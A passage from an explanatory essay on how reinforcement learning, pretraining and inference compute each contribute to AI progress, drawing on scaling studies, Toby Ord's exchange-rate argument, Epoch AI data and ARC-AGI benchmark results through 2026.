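The gain also varies by task. With the longest reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed no gain. Reasoning models barely improved at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because a program can check a maths answer but not a short story, which makes maths easier to train on.

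Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 depends on a rough average that holds mainly for maths, science and programming. By the same measure, a very large gain can correspond to a pretraining run that is impossible because there isn't enough text for it.

### How far reinforcement learning goes on one model

A developer who gives a model more reinforcement learning would like to know how much better it will get. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on this question. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it regularly on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The scores followed

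R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where R(C) is the share of problems solved after an amount C of compute, R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out just below A. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 65% for A, 4,000 GPU-hours for M and 1 for B, it looks like this:

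| GPU-hours | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% |
| 4,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 40,000 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% |

In this example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours adds 11 points, and the next tenfold increase adds less than 2.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and then letting the run continue to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction, and the fitted ceiling was 64.5%. A power law, the type of formula used for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to nearly the same data.

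The ceiling depends on the training setup and the model, however. In one comparison, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but also raised the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, passed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher.

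Some of what a run achieves therefore depends on how a developer divides the compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) derives rules for how many attempts a model should make during training, and finds that the best way to divide the compute depends on the base model and the practice problems. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly constant and compares using it for a larger model, more attempts, longer attempts or more updates.

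### Pretraining sets how much reinforcement learning can add

Llama 4 Scout's advantage is a hint that the two kinds of training depend on each other, but Scout is only one model. Testing this takes many combinations of both, which would cost too much with full-size models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used small chess networks instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games played online. They then taught the networks to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran reinforcement learning on puzzles with a known best line, rewarding a network only if it got every move in the line right.

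For 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results fitted

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the reinforcement-learning compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Pretraining enters twice. The better a network predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, the higher its score afterwards at the same compute. And g, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, grew with the amount of pretraining data. A network that had read more games got more out of each additional hour of practice.

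The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore depends on the total. With little compute, a network did best when most of it went to pretraining, because reinforcement learning doesn't help much if the network rarely finds the right line. With more compute, the best share for reinforcement learning grew, rising from 5% to 32% for the network with 20 million parameters.

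Shen and colleagues also examined which moves reinforcement learning strengthened, which bears on the dispute between Yue and colleagues and their critics. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability of less than 5% into the top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong one. In the larger networks, reinforcement learning hardly changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. More pretraining raised that share more than reinforcement learning did.

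The chess networks are tiny, and a game with 81 possible tokens is very different from ordinary language. The team repeated part of the experiment on maths with a 1-billion-parameter language model, stopping its pretraining at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again gave higher scores and faster improvement. But the team varied only the amount of text, not the size of the model.

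### Ord's exchange rate

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning with inference compute, the compute a model uses to produce an answer, and reached a pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. He started from two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. Both plot AIME scores against compute, on a logarithmic scale that covers a hundredfold range.

- With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%.
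- With 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%.

Since the second rise is about half as steep, Ord estimates that raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. He finds the same in a later graph for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26% to 88%. At this rate, ten times more reinforcement learning improves the score about as much as letting the model write three times as much.

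Ord cites other researchers' estimate that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute matches a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, the usual jump between GPT generations. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, matching that jump would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

This hadn't mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training costs. The table starts from Epoch AI's example of $20 million for pretraining and increases spending on reinforcement learning tenfold at each step.

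| Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | $20.2 million | |
| $2 million | $22 million | 1.1 times |
| $20 million | $40 million | 1.8 times |
| $200 million | $220 million | 5.5 times |
| $2 billion | $2.02 billion | 9.2 times |

According to Ord, each row adds roughly the same improvement, but the early ones take almost no extra compute and the later ones take nearly ten times as much as the one before. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had already used as much compute as its pretraining. Ord expected only one more tenfold step after GPT-5 to take little extra compute.

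Epoch AI had independently reached a similar view of the costs but a different view of what would follow. Reinforcement learning was growing fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, and Epoch expected it to take up so much of the budget that this growth couldn't last much more than a year. After that, Epoch thought developers would go back to increasing total training compute.

### How well the exchange rate holds up

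The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At the rate in the o1 graph, 33 points for every hundredfold increase, a 60-point rise takes a factor of about 4,300. The o3 graph gives about 7,400. For a GPT-sized jump, the estimates are roughly 300,000 and 640,000 instead of a million. That is still far more than anyone can afford, so Ord's conclusion holds.

His inputs are a bigger problem. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, and that Ord reads the slopes from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with their improved recipe as with plain GRPO. If OpenAI's slope had doubled since o1, a gain that took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute would take only 100 times as much,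 and reinforcement learning would be as efficient as inference. Epoch AI notes, however, that Khatri and colleagues' runs were much smaller than OpenAI's.

Ord also treats the exchange rate as constant. In Shen and colleagues' chess networks, the slope depended on the amount of pretraining, so a rate measured on o1 might not apply to a model with a much stronger base. Khatri and colleagues' curve suggests an error in the opposite direction, because if a single model's score flattens out, a straight line through the middle of the curve overstates the gains from the last tenfold increases in compute.

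Epoch AI agrees with Ord on the role of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, mainly because they learn to use long outputs well. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to let models do more steps in each forward pass, which matches what Hu and colleagues found in the Qwen models. Harder tasks therefore cost more to run, though the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

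### What is known about the models of 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and attributed it to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what its users intend). A year earlier, Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with that prediction but doesn't give figures for compute, size or data.

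The public databases don't have one either. In late September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, though there may be larger runs that aren't publicly known. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run in September 2026 would use around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is only an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published the same month, estimates the computing capacity available to five large developers. Its estimates combine research, training and answering users, so they don't show how much compute went into any one model.

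Prices are a weak clue to model size. GPT-4.5 cost developers $150 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs $50. A cheaper model may be smaller, or it may run on better chips with more efficient software.

The scores at launch are mixed. These are OpenAI's own figures for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
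| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level maths) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

GPQA scores are too close to 100% to show much progress, but scores on the programming and biology tests aren't, and Astra gained almost nothing on them. GPT-4.5, by contrast, had improved on GPT-4o by several points or more on every test in its announcement. The evidence is too thin to conclude that Astra's gains come from targeted practice and not from pretraining, because Sol is itself a strong reasoning model, and OpenAI chose which tests to publish. It didn't include SimpleQA, the test on which pretraining had helped GPT-4.5 most.

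OpenAI also reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than Sol. Epoch AI had noticed in February that models were getting better at answering in a single forward pass, and that reinforcement learning didn't seem to be the cause. Astra's fewer steps could therefore come from a larger or better pretraining run, but they could also come from a looped design or more training on similar problems.

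The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to overall progress than any single test because it combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The last column is the average rise per year since the row above.

| Model | Released | Index | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
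| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Four models give only a rough picture. Using more models, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later update, with data up to 1 September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress therefore hasn't slowed since GPT-5, although a slowdown might have been expected if Ord was right that developers were running out of ways to improve models through reinforcement learning with little extra compute. But he allowed for one more such step, and developers may also have gone back to larger pretraining runs, as Epoch AI predicted.

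The acceleration is hard to attribute to one cause. Its estimated date, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI introduced o1, so either the estimate is imprecise or something besides reasoning training was already speeding up progress.

### Why the causes can't be separated from outside

To measure how much data, size, methods and reasoning training each contributed to a gain, we would need models that differ in only one of them. Developers have no reason to build such models for sale. A new generation normally combines more text, a different size, better training methods and more reinforcement learning, and companies publish few details.

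Distillation makes even complete compute figures hard to interpret. If a large model writes the practice examples for a small one, part of the small model's ability comes from the large model's training. Epoch AI asks whether the large model's training compute should count towards the small model's total, and there is no obvious right answer. Distillation can also blur the line between pretraining and reasoning training, as it did with DeepSeek-V3.

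The AIME scores from earlier show how little is available, even for models from one company.

| AIME 2024 | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's pretraining | 9.3% | 74% (o1) |
| GPT-4.5's pretraining | 36.7% | no published score |

The top row also assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The missing score would show whether the gain from a larger pretraining run grows or shrinks once a model has learned to reason.

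Even with that score, there might not be a single answer. If it were 95%, the larger pretraining run would add 27 points to a model without reasoning training and 21 points to a model with it. Reasoning training would add 65 points to the small base and 58 to the large one. Each gain depends on the other, partly because no score can go above 100%. Shen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite pattern on a harder test, where no model is near the top, with pretraining adding more after reinforcement learning than before it. Only a developer could fill in such a table for a large model, by training each combination separately as Shen and colleagues did for their chess networks.

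## What more computation per answer bought on ARC-AGI puzzles

A developer can also use more compute on each answer without changing the trained model. One of the longest records of the effect comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation he co-founded, now runs the series.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour, 0 is an empty cell, and each grid has three rows, listed from the top.

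| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 300, 000, 050 | 000, 000, 350 |
| Example 2 | 070, 200, 070 | 000, 070, 270 |
| Test | 406, 400, 000 | ? |

The coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns, so the answer is 000, 400, 406. Example 1 also fits a rule in which each column keeps only one coloured cell, at the bottom, but Example 2 rules that out because both 7s remain.

Memorized answers help little because every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize keeps its scoring puzzles off the web. People do well on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private part of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. At least two untrained members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

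### Years of larger models, then o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Much larger training runs had raised the score by about five points in four years, while simple programs that tried combinations of grid operations had reached up to 50% long before that.

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results with 6 and with 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

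| Puzzles | Attempts | Solved | Tokens per puzzle | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 100 hidden | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 |

This is close to a natural experiment, since the test stayed the same while the models changed. But o3 differed from GPT-4o in several ways at once, because it had reasoning training, wrote far more text and made several attempts. OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

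The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had previewed, and did worse. The technology site The Decoder reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. That is still eight to ten times GPT-4o's score, but a smaller gain than the preview suggested.

On the hidden puzzles, each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the higher-compute setting ran more attempts of the same length. With six attempts, o3 was already 70 points ahead of GPT-4o, and the other 1,018 attempts added 12 points. Most of the jump must therefore have come from o3's training and its long chains of thought, and only a small part from repeated attempts.

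### A longer chain, a vote or a search

There are three main ways to use more compute on one answer, and they do different things.

A model can write a longer chain of thought, which is the only one of the three that lengthens the serial computation.

A model can also make many separate attempts and give the most common answer. Suppose it produces the right grid on 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong grid on 25%, with the rest scattered over many others. With six attempts, chance largely decides which of the two wins. With 1,024, the right grid beats its rival about 98% of the time, but if the percentages were swapped, the wrong grid would win just as often. More attempts make the model's most likely answer more certain to be chosen, whether or not it is right. For the same reason, GPT-4o gained little on the AIME from taking the most common of 64 answers.

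Generating many answers and checking them can find a correct answer that a model rarely produces. If a model finds the rule on only 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 6% with 6 attempts and over 99.99% with 1,024. The system then has to recognise the right one. This is easier for ARC puzzles than for most tasks, because a model can write its rule as a short program and run it on the example pairs. A program that fails on an example must be wrong, but a wrong program can still pass them all, as the one-cell-per-column rule would if Example 2 were missing.

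OpenAI hasn't published how o3 combined its attempts. Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report, speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model judged them. He thought the second model might make mistakes on unfamiliar problems because it couldn't run the steps and look at the result.

Many later systems did run their rules. ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback, and revises it. In December 2025, a loop built by the start-up Poetiq solved 54% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $30 each, compared with 37.6% at $2.20 each for Claude Opus 4.5 without such a loop. Some of that gap may come from differences between the underlying models. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, lists two conditions for the method to work. The model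 must know enough about the subject, and there must be feedback that a program can verify. Few tasks outside mathematics, programming and puzzles meet the second condition so clearly.

### How a logarithmic axis hides the price

Charts of accuracy against cost usually have a logarithmic cost axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. Suppose a model gains ten percentage points of accuracy with each step.

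| Cost per puzzle | Solved | Cost of each additional solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | |
| $1 | 50% | $9 |
| $10 | 60% | $90 |
| $100 | 70% | $900 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $9,000 |

On the logarithmic chart, these data points form a straight line and progress looks steady. On an ordinary axis running to $1,000, the first three would fall in the leftmost 1%, and the rest of the curve would be nearly flat. The last ten points of score cost a thousand times as much as the first ten.

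Costs rose even more steeply for o3. On the hidden puzzles, the large setting cost $453,320 more than the small one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle, compared with $35 per solved puzzle at the small setting. The score rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, solving the remaining puzzles would have cost more than $100 million in total, or roughly $8 million each.

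The line also has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects a model's results at different effort levels into a curve, and notes that these curves typically flatten as thinking time grows.

A logarithmic axis is still sensible because prices also fall by large factors. About eleven months after o3's preview, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per puzzle, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). That is about a fiftieth of o3's $26. A result that needs a hundred times the budget today may be affordable in a year or two.

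However, the size of the fall depends on which cost is used for o3. The dollar figures are token counts multiplied by a list price, and ARC Prize has changed that price twice. The forum post uses the figure at the time, $200 per puzzle, which would make the fall four hundredfold. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* quotes $6,677 for the six-attempt run on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for the same run. ARC Prize seems to have missed this run when it last updated the prices. The other three rows in the table match the latest price, $80 per million tokens, which would put this run at about $8,900.

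### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its designers chose puzzles that are harder for AI. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 on it in spring 2025, o3 scored below 3%. By July 2026, several models had scored about 90% or higher.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to try each action to learn what it does. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a level inefficiently gets less credit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve all the games.

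When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows later scores. ARC Prize tests models with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and now also with a "Provider Adapter" that uses the developer's own features. Most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, but the standard-harness scores from October on come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the foundation's December announcement.

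| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
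| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores have risen faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. They took more than four years to go from 0% to 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 15 months to go from under 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

The early ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones, though. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a limit on spending per game and a new prompt that explicitly invited models to pass notes to themselves. By then, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% at a cost of more than $10,000. A better prompt could explain part of the later gains, but hardly the whole rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

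### What a model remembers between moves

In both harnesses, the model receives the game state, chooses an action, and then receives the new state. The harnesses differ in what the model can still read when it chooses its next action.

The standard harness throws away the model's private reasoning after every action, but the model can still see its past moves and the notes it chose to keep. Once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move.

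The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, the model's own service summarises it, which OpenAI calls compaction. In OpenAI's tests on the public games, these two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

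ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra on its hidden games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort | Standard | Cost of the run | Adapter | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
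| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the standard harness, more effort helped a lot, except for a dip at "low".

Thinking harder also made these runs cheaper, whereas it made o3's runs more expensive. A model that has understood a game probably needs fewer moves, and each move means paying to process the whole conversation again. Thinking longer at the right moment is therefore a better use of compute than repeating the same thinking at every move. On the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

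It is hard to say which of the adapter's two features helped Astra more. Keeping private reasoning shouldn't matter much if the model writes none, yet the gap between harnesses is widest at the two lowest effort settings. Perhaps the summaries of earlier moves account for most of the gap there, or perhaps Astra still writes useful reasoning when its effort is set to none.

Either way, the standard harness removes written steps that later forward passes could have used. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar problem with the Tower of Hanoi when every request began in the middle of the puzzle. Astra handled this better than earlier models, partly because it wrote good notes. It invented a compact shorthand for its position, what it was carrying and the direction it faced, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

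Press reports also often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize's own results table lists Sol's standard score and Astra's adapter score in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, without labeling the harness.

### Engineering around the model

One sceptical reading of these results is that the software around the models has improved more than the models. There is good evidence that this software matters a lot. In December 2025, Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for under $8 each by adjusting the prompt and the code around GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) treats this result as a sign of optimisation for the test. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software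 company Strands Agents claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports a perfect score for an agent running on GPT-5.6. Both scores are vendors' figures, and Bedi's is for the 25 public games, which anyone can study in advance.

But the standard harness provides a control, because it is the same for every developer and changed only a little in 2026. The best score on it rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, which better engineering outside the model can't explain. The adapter's extra 16 to 48 points come partly from engineering, though of a rather ordinary kind. It gives the model a memory of its own thinking, which any human player has and which OpenAI says its products already have. It would be misleading to credit the model alone with results from harnesses that add more than memory. In one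 of these, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and patrol models. ARC Prize regards that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Another possibility is that developers trained their models on puzzles like these. OpenAI did so with the preview version of o3. ARC Prize also found signs of such training in later models, which used the right colour names for the digits in the puzzle files without being told which digit meant which colour.

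Specialised training clearly raises scores on ARC-AGI puzzles. NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with a model of only 4 billion parameters, tuned for the task. It scored 24% at about $0.20 per puzzle and beat far larger general models. In the 2026 competition, according to Faisal, the winning system reached 91.25%, and a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard. According to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI and no internet access. A network of 76 million parameters can't have much general knowledge or reasoning ability, so a good part of the ARC-AGI-2 score must be learnable as a narrow skill.

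Scores on one version also transfer badly to the next. The o3 preview solved 75.7% of ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts, and Chollet predicted it might get under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The released version got under 3%. In the 2026 results, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The drop on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that the grid puzzles don't measure a general ability to cope with novelty, but its games also require exploration and a long memory, which could explain part of the drop.

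### How much is adaptation

Hidden test sets rule out memorized answers, as ARC Prize notes about ARC-AGI-3, but they don't rule out practice on similar material. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the games than for the grids, though, because a player has to discover the goal of each game, and Astra did so efficiently. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Random trial and error couldn't produce that result, because wasted moves count as actions. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles.

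Most plausibly, recent models adapt to new problems, but only to kinds their training has prepared them for. It is unclear how broad those kinds are. The best evidence comes from versions of the test that developers haven't seen, and so far models have done badly on each new version at first. Results from the first months after a version's release are therefore more informative than the high scores that come later.

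Adaptation is still expensive. With 55 games in ARC Prize's hidden set, Astra's best standard run cost about $475 per game, and its best adapter run about $340. Human testers got about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC-AGI-1 has simpler puzzles, which Chollet had estimated cost about $5 each for a human to solve. In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro cost about a tenth of that.

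ARC Prize takes a position between the enthusiasts and the sceptics. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and argued that training a bigger GPT-4 would never have produced it. He also said it wasn't artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In September 2026 it called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but didn't claim it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will require models to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.
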